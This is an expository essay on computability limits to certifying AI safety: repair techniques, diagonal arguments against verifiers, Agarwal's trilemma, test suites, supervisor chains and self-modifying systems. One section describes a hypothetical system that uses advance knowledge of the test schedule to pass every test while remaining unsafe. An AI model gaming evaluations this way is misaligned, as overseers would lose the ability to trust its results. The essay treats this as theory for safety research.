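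Some requirements ask a policy to do something, not just to avoid doing harm. To study them in the toy setting, let the outputs again be 0 and 1, but let 1 now mean that the policy helps. Call a policy good if it outputs 1 on at least one input. A perfect repair technique would be a computable technique A, always returning a program, that meets two conditions:

- A(π) is good for every policy π.
- If π is already good, A(π) behaves exactly as π does.

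The output check meets the corresponding conditions for safety on all total policies. For goodness, no technique can meet them.

To prove this, take any computable technique A. By the recursion theorem, we can write a policy g that uses its own code to compute A(g), the policy that A produces from g. The policy g searches in stages for an input on which A(g) helps. At stage m, it runs A(g) for m steps on each of the inputs 1 to m. On input n, g carries out stages 1 to n − 1. It outputs 1 if stage n − 1 is the first in which a run of A(g) outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

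Suppose A is a perfect repair technique. Then A(g) is good, so it outputs 1 on some input and the search succeeds at some stage. Let m be the first such stage, and let x be an input on which the search found a 1. Then g outputs 1 on input m + 1 and 0 on every other input. This makes g good, so A(g) must behave exactly as g does. But x is at most m, so A(g) outputs 1 on x while g outputs 0, a contradiction. Therefore A is not a perfect repair technique.

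For example, suppose the search first succeeds at stage 10, because A(g) outputs 1 on input 3 after ten steps. Then g outputs 1 on input 11 and on no other input. The technique should have left g unchanged, but A(g) outputs 1 on input 3 and g does not.

If the search never succeeds, A(g) never outputs 1, so the technique has failed to make g good. Either way, A fails on g. The policy g is also total, because each stage has a step limit. The proof therefore holds even if we allow only total policies, unlike the repaired version of Yao's argument, which needed a policy that sometimes runs forever. It also covers every computable technique, including one that runs a policy on a million later inputs before it answers on the first.

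This argument succeeds where Yao's failed because A has to leave good policies unchanged. That condition makes what A is allowed to return depend on the original policy, so g can affect it, and A can't ignore its input as the replacing technique does.

The result is narrower than it may sound. A technique that sets the output on input 1 to 1 and leaves everything else alone makes every policy good. It isn't a perfect repair technique, because it alters good policies that output 0 on input 1, but an extra helpful answer is a minor defect. The limit matters more when an extra answer does harm, as when a medical system recommends treatment for a healthy patient.

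Hamlen and colleagues published a closely related theorem about program rewriters, which change a program before it runs. To enforce a requirement, a rewriter must make every program meet it and preserve the behaviour of programs that already do. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) calls these two conditions security and transparency. Hamlen and colleagues show that no rewriter can enforce the requirement that a program halts on at least one input.

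Their proof uses the supposed rewriter to decide whether a given program M halts on at least one input, which no program can do for every M. They first build a program M′ that takes a number i and an input σ, runs M on σ for i steps, and halts only if M halts within those steps. The rewriter turns M′ into a program that must halt on some pair (i, σ), and a search will find such a pair. They then run M on that σ for i steps. If M halts, it halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, M′ runs forever on that pair, so the rewriter has changed what M′ does. The rewriter may do this only if M′ never halts on any pair, which means that M never halts on any input. The policy g shows a similar fact more directly, because it is an explicit policy on which a given technique fails.

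### A deadline for helping

The limit disappears if a good policy must help by a known deadline. Let N be a fixed number, and call a total policy punctual if it outputs 1 on at least one of the inputs 1 to N. The following technique makes every total policy punctual and leaves punctual policies unchanged:

1. On every input except N, output whatever the original policy outputs.
2. On input N, run the original policy on inputs 1 to N − 1. If it outputs 1 on any of them, output whatever it outputs on N. If not, output 1.

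If the original policy helps before N, the technique changes nothing. The same is true if the policy first helps on N, because it already outputs 1 there. If the policy doesn't help by N, it was not punctual, and the technique makes it output 1 on N.

Without a deadline, a policy may still be good after any number of 0s, because it may help on the next input. The policy g relies on this, since it waits until A(g) has helped and then helps once. With a deadline N, g's single 1 may come after N, in which case g is not punctual and the technique is free to change it. The deadline must be the same for all policies because, although every good policy helps by some point, a technique can't work out in general where that point is.

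Schneider makes the same distinction for computer security. No monitor can enforce a rule that no user may wait forever for a resource, because however long a user has waited, the resource might still arrive. If the rule sets a maximum waiting time, a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor must also be able to prevent it. A monitor can enforce a maximum counted in program steps by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit, but it can't enforce one measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

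### Two techniques that cover every policy

Without a deadline, every computable technique fails to repair some policy perfectly, but no single policy makes every technique fail. Two simple techniques show this. Technique I changes nothing, and technique G replaces every policy with one that outputs 1 on every input. A technique succeeds on a policy if the resulting policy is good and, when the original policy was already good, behaves the same as the original.

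If a policy is good, technique I succeeds because it returns the policy unchanged. If a policy is not good, technique G succeeds because it returns a good policy and there was no good behaviour to preserve. So no policy defeats both techniques, and the valid theorem therefore has the opposite order of quantifiers from Yao's.

In the previous section, applying T and U one after the other gave a technique with no gaps, but the same approach fails for I and G. Applying them in either order amounts to applying G alone, which wrongly replaces good policies. Using both therefore requires choosing between them according to whether the policy is good. No program can always choose correctly, because such a program would give a perfect repair technique, which the limit on repair rules out.

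A technique that changes policies can guarantee a decidable requirement, meaning one that a program can check for any policy, as long as at least one policy meets it. Hamlen and colleagues show this for program rewriters. Their rewriter tests the program, returns it unchanged if it passes, and returns a fixed acceptable program if it fails.

### Which requirements a technique can enforce

A rewriter can also enforce many requirements that no program can decide. Hamlen and colleagues use examples to show how much three approaches differ: static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs; monitoring, which watches the run and intervenes; and rewriting.

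| Requirement on a program | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the part of a disk that starts the computer | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The requirement never to give a harmful output and the rule about the disk are both what computer scientists call safety properties, meaning that any violation happens at a definite point in a run and nothing later can repair it. Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rewriter can build such a monitor into the program itself, which is how the output check works.

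A rewriter can stop a program from reacting to a secret file without determining whether it would have reacted. A monitor would have to determine how the program would have behaved without the file, which is the information-flow problem again. A rewriter can change the program so that any request for a list of files returns a list without the secret one. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

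Ray extends this theory to AI agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate that approves or blocks each action can enforce a requirement without disturbing compliant agents if and only if two conditions hold. The requirement must be a safety property, and a program must be able to recognise whether the actions so far have broken it, given correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. For example, a gate cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it disturbs an agent that would have confirmed. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve this problem.

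Hamlen and colleagues show that requirements do not always become harder to enforce as they become harder to decide. One of their requirements is that a program must halt on exactly the same inputs as a universal machine, a program that can run any other program. Deciding this is harder than deciding whether a program halts on at least one input. A computer can list all the programs that halt on some input, but it can't list all the programs that match the universal machine, or all those that don't. Yet a rewriter can easily enforce the match by replacing every program with the universal machine. Programs that already matched keep their behaviour, and the rest now match. In the same way, the replacing technique perfectly enforces the toy requirement of outputting 0 on every input.

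## Certifying that a policy is safe

The techniques in the previous section change a policy, so they can be applied without determining whether it was already safe. A certifier must judge the policy without changing it. The diagonal method works much better against certifiers than against techniques. It shows that any single verifier that always answers is wrong about some policy. It also gives a true theorem about lists, close in form to the one Yao wanted for techniques.

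### A program that contradicts its verifier

Suppose a verifier V reads the code of any policy and always answers "safe" or "unsafe". Melo and colleagues build a policy that V misclassifies. They start with an ordinary model and change it so that, on at least one input, it runs V on its own code. If V answers "safe", the model gives an output that the judge function rejects. If V answers "unsafe", it gives one that the judge function approves.

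In the toy setting, let m be a program that consults V in this way on input 1 and outputs 0 on every other input. V is wrong about m whichever answer it gives, because m is unsafe exactly when V calls it safe.

Melo and colleagues allow any original model, but the argument only works if that model is harmless on every input except the chosen one. Otherwise the changed model would be unsafe regardless of what it did on that input, so the answer "unsafe" would be correct.

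The recursion theorem guarantees that m can use its own code. Melo and colleagues note that a program on a real computer can copy the part of memory that holds its instructions. They compare V to a librarian's catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. If one author looks up her own entry and does the opposite, the catalogue must be wrong about her book, though it may be right about all the others.

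The diagonal argument is much older than its use in AI alignment. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) imagined a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. Either report would be wrong, so no detector can be right about every program. Antivirus software has still caught many viruses, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Security engineers have to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

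The argument also requires V to halt on every input. If V runs forever on the code of m, then m gives no output on input 1 and does no harm on any input, so m is safe and V has not misclassified it.

### No policy fools every verifier

The program m is built to make V give the wrong answer about it, but another verifier may answer correctly. Let V′ be a verifier that gives the correct answer for m and otherwise copies V. Since m calls V and not V′, its behavior doesn't depend on what V′ outputs, so V′ remains correct about m. A new program that calls V′ in the same way will make V′ give the wrong answer about that program.

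No single policy, however cleverly designed, can make every verifier misclassify it. One possible verifier labels every policy "safe", and another labels every policy "unsafe". Any given policy is either safe or unsafe, so one of these two verifiers is right about it. Both are useless, but a theorem about all verifiers would have to cover them.

More generally, two verifiers that always answer can both be wrong about a policy only if they give the same answer about it. A single policy can defeat a whole list of verifiers only if they can all make the same kind of error. Soundness ensures that any errors are of the same kind, because a sound certifier can fail only by withholding approval from a safe policy.

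### A list of sound certifiers

For any computably enumerable list of sound certifiers, there is a safe policy that none of them certifies. This holds even if the certifiers have no time limit and may run forever without returning an answer.

To prove this, let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the certifiers, in the order in which some program lists them. If the list is finite, repeat it so that it never runs out. By the recursion theorem, we can write a policy u that uses its own code and does the following on input x:

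1. Run the listing program until it has produced the first x certifiers.
2. Run each of these on the code of u for at most x steps.
3. Output 1 if any of them has declared u safe, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose some certifier cₖ declares u safe after t steps. Let x be the larger of k and t. On input x, the policy u runs at least the first k certifiers for at least t steps, so it finds the approval and outputs 1. That makes u unsafe, which contradicts the soundness of cₖ. Therefore no certifier on the list ever declares u safe. So u never finds an approval and outputs 0 on every input, which makes it safe.

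For example, suppose c₃ approved u after 50 steps. On input 50, u would run the first 50 certifiers for 50 steps each, find the approval from c₃ and output 1. It would also output 1 on every larger input.

The policy u is also total, because it does only a finite amount of work on each input, so the certifiers would still fail if the policy space were restricted to total policies.

The policy u reacts to verdicts about itself, whereas Yao's diagonal policy reacts to what a technique does to a different policy, which left a gap in the proof. If a certifier is assumed to be sound, its approval of u leads to a contradiction. Every certifier on the list must therefore withhold approval from u, so this one policy defeats them all.

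### A safe policy that a formal system cannot prove safe

The theorem has consequences even for a list with one entry. One certifier searches through all the proofs in a formal system F and declares a policy safe when it finds a proof that the policy never outputs 1. Here F is a set of axioms and rules that a program can check, with enough arithmetic to describe what programs do.

This certifier is sound if F is consistent, meaning that F does not prove contradictory statements. If a policy outputs 1 on some input, F can prove this from the steps of the run, so a proof that the policy never outputs 1 would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, the theorem gives a policy that is safe but that F cannot prove safe.

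Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In the form he uses, a consistent formal system of this kind leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted. He infers that some AI systems are safe although the formal system cannot prove it. The policy u provides an unproved statement about a policy's safety, which Gödel's theorem, as he uses it, does not guarantee.

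No certifier approves u, even though a short argument has just shown that u is safe, because that argument depends on the premise that the certifiers are sound. F cannot prove this premise about its own proof search. If F could prove its own consistency, it could repeat the argument and prove that u is safe, and the search would then approve u. This is the second part of Gödel's result, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

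Every policy can therefore be proven safe or unsafe by some method. Undecidability rules out only a single method that works for every policy. Anyone can prove that an unsafe policy is unsafe by running it on an input where it does harm, and anyone who accepts that the listed certifiers are sound can prove that u is safe. In the preprint of their paper, Melo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that many AIs "can not be proven to be aligned or not".

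### Lists that no program can produce

The theorem would be false if "countable" replaced "computably enumerable". For every safe program p, let cₚ be the certifier that approves a policy exactly when its code is identical to p. Since p is safe, cₚ is sound. There is one such certifier for each safe program, so the collection is countable, and every safe policy has a certifier in the collection that approves it.

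The construction of u fails at its first step for this collection because no program can list the certifiers that u has to run. A program that listed them would also list exactly the safe programs, which is impossible.

Each of these certifiers only compares two texts, so they are all easy to run. The difficulty is knowing which ones are sound. The certifier that approves only p is useful if p is safe and dangerous otherwise, and comparing the texts does not show whether p is safe.

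This exception offers little practical help. Any finite list is computably enumerable, so the theorem covers all the certifiers anyone has built, provided that they are sound. If one is unsound, the conclusion may fail, because that certifier might approve u, which would then output 1 from some input onwards.

Once someone has found u, we can easily certify it by adding a certifier that approves only the code of u. This certifier is sound because u is safe. But the longer list is still computably enumerable, so the same construction produces a new safe policy u′ that no certifier on the list approves. Adding a certifier for u′ again leaves some safe policy that no certifier on the list approves.

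A program could make these additions automatically, since it can compute each list's uncertified policy from the list. It could even keep adding certifiers forever. But all the certifiers it ever adds, together with the original ones, still form a computably enumerable list, so there is still a safe policy that none of them certifies.

### Lost programs and lost behaviours

The policy u outputs 0 on every input, and so does the short program that prints 0 immediately. A certifier that recognises the short program by its text will approve it. The original list does not certify u, but a user who wants u's behaviour can get it from a certified program.

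This is little consolation in the toy setting, because a total safe policy can behave in only one way. The same point holds when there are many harmless outputs, as long as a program can compute whether an output is harmful. Let W be a certifier that approves a program exactly when its text is the output check from the previous section wrapped around some other program. W only needs to compare the text with a template.

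W is sound because a program inside an output check never gives a harmful output. W also approves at least one program for every safe behaviour, because putting a safe policy inside an output check does not change its behaviour.

A very simple certifier can thus cover every safe behaviour while missing most safe programs. If nobody can certify a policy, its owner can often wrap it in the output check and certify the result. This does not work if the owner may not alter the program, and it has the same limits as the output check, especially the need for a computable judge. Within those limits, the list theorem restricts which program texts a fixed set of certifiers can approve, but it does not rule out any safe behaviour.

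### Agarwal's trilemma

The certifiers on the list could take any amount of time, but another impossibility claim adds a time limit. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, though it can have any two of these properties. A tractable verifier finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system's description.

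The first of the argument's two parts concerns computation. A verifier that is both sound and complete must solve a problem that is NP-hard for ordinary feedforward networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for architectures that can run any program. A later section covers the hardness results for networks.

A verifier that finishes in polynomial time can test a system on only finitely many inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned system can behave identically on all of those inputs, so the verifier gives both the same verdict. It is unsound if it approves both and incomplete if it rejects both.

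Agarwal illustrates this with a simple family of systems. The input x is a number from 0 to 1. Each system has one parameter θ, also from 0 to 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The desired output here is 1, the reverse of the toy setting. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the input range, which means θ is at most 0.05.

The system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, and the one with θ = 0.06 is not. Their outputs differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06, so a verifier that never tests an input in that range cannot tell them apart.

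Agarwal also calculates how much a sound verifier must miss. Suppose it tries n inputs, which cut the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals. At least one interval has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Now place the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that interval. All systems whose θ lies inside the interval give the same outputs on the n inputs, although those in the lower half are aligned and those in the upper half are not. A sound verifier has to reject them all, including the aligned ones in the lower half, whose values of θ cover a width of at least

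1/(2(n + 1)).

This gap is 0.05 with 9 queries and 0.0005 with 999. More queries shrink it, but no finite number reduces it to zero.

### A verifier that reads the parameter

A verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This always gives the right answer and needs no queries, so a verifier for this family can be sound, complete and tractable, contrary to the trilemma the family is meant to illustrate.

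Agarwal's definitions allow a verifier to read the system's parameters, since the verification procedure takes the system itself as input and its time limit depends on the size of the parameters. The proof of the second part nevertheless assumes that the verdict depends only on the outputs the verifier has observed. A polynomial-time verifier makes only polynomially many queries, but it can also read the parameters and reason about them.

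Even a verifier that can only run the system can do far better than the formula suggests. Agarwal's calculation puts the boundary in the worst possible place after the verifier has chosen its queries. But the boundary is part of the definition of alignment, so the verifier should already know it. If the boundary is 0.05, the verifier can make one query at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned, so the verifier approves it. If the output is 0, then θ is at least 0.05, and the verifier rejects the system. This verifier is sound, and it wrongly rejects only the system with θ exactly equal to 0.05.

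The calculation also assumes that the verifier chooses all its queries in advance. If it instead chose each query based on the earlier answers, it could halve the range of possible values of θ each time, even without knowing the boundary. Nine such queries narrow θ to an interval of width 1/512, so the worst boundary leaves a gap of about 0.001 instead of 0.05.

The two parts, which Agarwal presents as independent barriers, are equivalent as statements and differ only in their proofs. "A sound and complete verifier is not tractable" and "a sound and tractable verifier is not complete" both mean that no verifier has all three properties. Agarwal argues that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP, which would make the problem for feedforward networks tractable. But in that case a fast procedure could settle the question from the network's weights, and the limit on queries would not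 apply to it.

The second proof establishes a result about verifiers with no access to the code or weights, such as an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a chatbot. The first proof supports the trilemma for verifiers that can read everything, provided that verification is hard for the systems being checked. Großmann cites Agarwal in arguing against general guarantees, but describes such theorems as worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

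The claim that any two of the properties are achievable also needs a qualification. Agarwal's example of a sound and complete method is a solver that handles networks of bounded size and may take exponential time. No such method exists for arbitrary programs, however long it runs, because a sound and complete certifier could be used to list exactly the safe programs, which is impossible. For a complete and tractable method, Agarwal suggests using a proxy score for alignment, such as the training reward. This method is complete only relative to the score, since it would reject an aligned system that scored badly.

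Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a trained network with 2 inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was meant to output at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The verifier, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through the layers to calculate a guaranteed lower limit for the output. It certified the property for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but not for the whole square, where its lower limit was only 0.0002.

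Agarwal takes this as a measurement of the gap that finite queries must leave. But interval bound propagation makes no queries. It computes its bound from the weights, and the bound is loose because the method tracks each unit's range and ignores how the units vary together. It is also unclear whether the verifier missed anything, since the network was 95% accurate on a grid of points and may have broken the rule somewhere in the square. An exact check would be easy for a network this small. Each hidden unit changes its behaviour along one line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most 529 regions. The output is linear within each region, so a program could find its minimum over the square by checking the regions' corners.

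Gumbau Mezquita defends a version of the trilemma that does not rely on queries. He argues that checking a fixed finite system can take infeasibly long in the worst case. He also uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which states that no program can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations.

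Few developers need to answer the question in the second part. They have to certify the configurations that will actually run, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is decidable for any one of them. He replies that a system that can modify itself might turn into any other configuration, but whether it could depends on how it modifies itself.

### Finite test suites

Developers often judge a system by its behaviour on a set of test inputs. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is still unsafe. This theorem is correct, unlike the one on universal techniques, and its proof needs no diagonal argument.

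The proof assumes that there are more possible inputs than tests, so some input is untested. A policy that gives a harmful output on that input and a safe output on every other passes every test but is unsafe. In the toy setting, if the tests are inputs 1 to 1,000, the policy that outputs 1 only on input 1,001 is an example. An architecture can implement such a policy if it can distinguish the untested input from the tested ones, which Yao reasonably treats as a weak requirement.

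The list theorem for certifiers has no analogue for test suites. Although every finite test suite misses some unsafe policy, each unsafe policy fails the suite that consists only of an input on which it does harm. A program can easily list the suites "inputs 1 to n" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each unsafe total policy fails all but finitely many of them.

The construction also requires the tests to be chosen before the policy. If a tester picks inputs at random after the policy is fixed, the results bound how often the policy does harm. A policy that is harmful on one input in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. Agarwal says ordinary evaluations give this kind of statistical assurance at best, since testers usually measure a substitute for alignment.

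Random tests are unlikely to find a policy's only harmful input. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit inputs, so a million random tests have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the harmful one. This may be acceptable if real inputs are equally random, because users will hardly ever enter the harmful one either, but not if someone knows that input and can supply it on purpose.

Claims based on tests therefore need to state what the tests cover. One of Agarwal's examples is OpenAI's 2023 claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure for OpenAI's internal test prompts, but it does not guarantee how GPT-4 will respond to other prompts.

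### Tests for a system that keeps changing

Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to a system that changes while its testers add more tests. At stage t, the testers try inputs 0 to t, and the system behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and breaks the rule on all later ones. At the next stage it has changed just enough to pass the extra test, so it always gets a perfect score even though it is still unsafe.

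He generalises this to any scheme that looks at a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves a system whose observed behaviour is entirely correct. He calls the construction diagonal in the exact sense of Cantor and Turing, but it is closer to Yao's argument about tests. The system uses advance information about the testers' inputs to behave well on them, without consulting the scheme about itself or reversing a verdict.

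This evasion works only if the system has the test schedule in advance, so one unscheduled test could expose it. Testers could also keep a copy of the system from stage 10 and give it the tests from stage 11, which it would fail.

Reading the code would expose the system even faster. At each stage, its program consists of a boundary, a correct output for inputs up to the boundary and a forbidden output for all the rest, so the forbidden output is visible in the code. Gumbau Mezquita's definition excludes verifiers that use this information, because the verdict may depend only on behaviour that the verifier has observed. He argues that any verifier that finishes must be limited in this way, since it cannot inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a verifier can establish a fact about infinitely many inputs from a finite text, as the certifier W does whenever it recognises an output check.

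### Supervisors for supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that replacing a fixed verifier with a chain of AI systems, each supervising the one before it, never guarantees safety. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can observe only part of that system's behaviour, so it misses some violations. A supervisor strong enough to observe all of it is itself a general, self-modifying system, and no algorithm can certify that it will keep supervising correctly. He applies this argument to proposals in which AI systems help people oversee more capable ones, such as debate, where two systems argue in front of a judge.

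The certifier W is a counterexample to the first half of this dilemma. It is extremely weak, since it only compares texts, but it never approves an unsafe program, and the programs inside the output checks can be arbitrarily powerful. W rejects many safe programs, so it fails Gumbau Mezquita's standard for an adequate supervisor, but a supervisor that sometimes withholds approval from a safe system can still be useful. W also never modifies itself, so it doesn't need another supervisor to check that it will stay the same.

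The second half of the dilemma depends on a theorem about self-modification, which Gumbau Mezquita represents as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. He then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor.

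This inference fails in his own example, where the property that corresponds to safety is being total. The rule turns each program into one that runs forever on every input except 0, so no successor is total. An algorithm that always answers "no" is therefore right about every program known to be total. The difficulty in the theorem comes from finding out which programs have the property to begin with, which the inference assumes is already known.

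The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose 0 and 2 are harmless outputs and the rule changes every 2 into a harmful 1. A safe program has a safe successor if and only if it never outputs 2. No algorithm can decide this for every safe program, because whether a program outputs 2 can depend on whether some computation ends.

So the answer depends on the rule for how a system rewrites itself, and developers may be able to choose that rule. Suppose the rule allows any rewrite that a program can compute, but always puts the new version inside a timed output check that the system cannot alter. Every successor is then safe, under the same assumptions about harm as before, and the system can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem applies only to rules that give at least one safe program an unsafe successor, so it does not cover this one.

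## Building systems that can be proved safe

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but developers can choose to build a program whose safety they know how to prove. This is the main reply to the undecidability results. Melo and colleagues give it in the same paper that applies Rice's theorem to AI, where they write, "The keyword here is arbitrary." They want alignment to follow from a system's design rather than be imposed afterwards on an arbitrary model.

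To refute this reply, a theorem would have to show that nobody can prove any useful program safe. That is far stronger than showing that no single method works for all programs, and none of the results discussed so far comes close to showing it.

### Proven parts and safe operations

The scheme of Melo and colleagues starts with a finite set of base models proved safe and a finite set of operations, each proved to produce a safe model when applied to safe models. Any system built from these models by finitely many of these operations is therefore safe, and the record of how it was built serves as its certificate.

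Suppose the outputs 0 and 2 are harmless and 1 is harmful. One operation takes three programs, p, q and r. It runs p, then runs q if p output 2 or r if p output 0. This preserves safety because the final output always comes from q or r. Averaging the outputs of two programs does not preserve safety, because the average of 0 and 2 is 1.

Großmann argues that alignment does not generally compose, so groups of aligned AI agents can still do harm. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He accepts that such studies do not show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. These results do not refute the scheme, because it allows only operations that come with a proof. They do suggest that builders cannot add cooperation between agents to the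 list of allowed operations without such a proof. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for future work.

### Why the system has to stop

Melo and colleagues also require that the whole system, including any loop around a model, reach a final state within a limited number of steps, and that no input can make it leave that state. The counter mentioned earlier could enforce this by fixing the system's output after a certain point. Alternatively, the reward function could make the penalty for running past the deadline larger than anything the system could gain.

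The limit has to be low enough to be useful. A computer with a megabit of memory has at most 2^1,000,000 memory states, but that bound is too large to help anyone check the system. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, with about 32 final states so that specialists can study each one. Even 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second, so a practical limit would have to be much lower.

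Some researchers say that if a system is guaranteed to halt, an algorithm can decide whether it is aligned, though it may turn out not to be. This requires a further condition, because when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no algorithm can check every policy that always halts. For any program M, let p be the policy that, given input n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has halted and 0 otherwise. If 1 is an unsafe output and 0 is a safe one, p always halts but is safe only if M never does. An algorithm that could check all such policies would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

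A fixed limit on the system's total running time, including the time it spends reading input, removes this difficulty. If the system runs for at most N steps and reads at most one bit per step, it can receive at most 2^N different input sequences, and a program could in principle try them all.

A proof of this kind covers the system as its builders made it. Melo and colleagues point out that anyone who can alter the outputs of a halting program can also make it provably misaligned. Critics of safety by construction therefore ask what happens when the system alters its own outputs.

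### Yudkowsky's reply to impossibility claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, answered a version of this objection in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). People often told him that Friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably benefits humanity, was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its source code and break any constraint. He replied that being able to do something does not imply wanting to do it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. An AI with good aims would likewise have a reason to reject a rewrite that made them worse.

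He also asked people to study the problem "in the best available technical detail, before declaring it impossible". Yampolskiy, who is much more pessimistic about controlling AI, quotes this passage with approval.

The reply about motives holds only for an AI that already has good aims and can foresee what a rewrite will do. It does not help with an AI that damages its aims by mistake. For that problem, Yudkowsky looked to computer chip design, where proving a chip correct took both human insight and computer algorithms. An AI that combined the two abilities might verify each change to its own code.

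We can sometimes predict what a program will do even if it modifies itself. Kornai gives the example of an AI that tries to square the circle with ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible, so the AI will fail however it rewrites itself.

An AI that has to approve its own successors faces a logical problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal system F proves that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor without knowing its future actions, the agent has to prove that whatever F proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a consistent system F can prove "if F proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor that uses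 a weaker formal system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

### A theorem about self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita argues that self-modification defeats certification altogether. His theorem, touched on in the previous section, concerns a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He fixes a set of acceptable behaviours and makes four assumptions, or hypotheses:

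- A program that never gives any output is not acceptable.
- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- The successor of a program that never gives any output is not acceptable.
- At least one acceptable program has an unacceptable successor.

No algorithm can then decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. The second hypothesis makes this property depend only on behaviour. The silent program has the property, since neither it nor its successor is acceptable, and the program in the fourth hypothesis lacks it.

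The first hypothesis does not fit the definition of safety used so far, under which a program that never produces an output is safe. In the toy setting, "acceptable" therefore has to mean both total (halting on every input) and safe.

The second hypothesis excludes some familiar kinds of change, such as neural network training, so the theorem does not cover them. A training step adjusts a network's weights, and two networks with different weights can give the same outputs before the step and different outputs after it.

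Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. He says such a system is no longer general, so only narrow AI can be certified as permanently safe.

### A system that never stops changing

A small example tests this conclusion. Let 0 and 2 be harmless and 1 harmful, and let the rule turn any program p into a successor that does the following:

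1. On input 1, output 2.
2. On any later input n, run p on input n − 1 and pass the result through an output check, which replaces 1 with 0.

Starting from the program that always outputs 0, the rule gives these versions:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one change | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
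| After three changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each version behaves differently from all the earlier ones, so the system never settles on a fixed behavior. Yet every version is total and safe, because the successor of a total program is always total and safe. Anyone can prove this for all future versions before the first change takes place.

The example meets the first three hypotheses. A successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour, and the successor of a silent program is not total because it answers only on input 1. The example fails only the fourth hypothesis, because no acceptable program has an unacceptable successor. The theorem therefore does not cover the example.

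The question in the theorem, whether a program and its successor differ in status, is undecidable even for this rule. The program that always outputs 1 is unacceptable but has an acceptable successor, while the silent program has the same status as its successor. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can therefore answer the question for every program. But we can know that a safe version will have a safe successor without such an algorithm.

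The changes in this example are dull, but the timed output check described earlier allows far more interesting ones, since a system can rewrite everything inside the check. Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes this when he discusses shielding, which surrounds an agent with a fixed monitor. He accepts that restricting the rule in this way can take a system outside his theorem, but says the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. If the harm function is computable, though, the check removes only slow answers and the ability to become harmful. If generality includes that ability, his conclusion is nearly true by definition.

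He also makes a broader claim, the "Expressivity Invariant", that no system able to run every program and modify itself without limit can be certified. A counterexample is an interpreter that runs any program on any data it is given and passes the result through an output check. It can run every program, including programs that rewrite themselves as they go. As long as the check stays in place and can detect harm, the interpreter is safe, and its text is enough to prove it.

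### Approving each new version

A developer might prefer to check each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita objects that if the new version starts work before the verifier has finished, an unchecked system is acting in the world in the meantime. He also argues that a series of separate certificates never amounts to one certificate of lasting safety.

Waiting solves the first problem. It also solves the second, provided that the system cannot alter the check that new versions must pass. Suppose a new version may run only after a fixed, sound certifier has approved it, and the old version keeps running if the certifier refuses. If the starting version is safe, every later version that runs is also safe, because a sound certifier approved it. Builders know this from the outset, without knowing which changes the system will propose.

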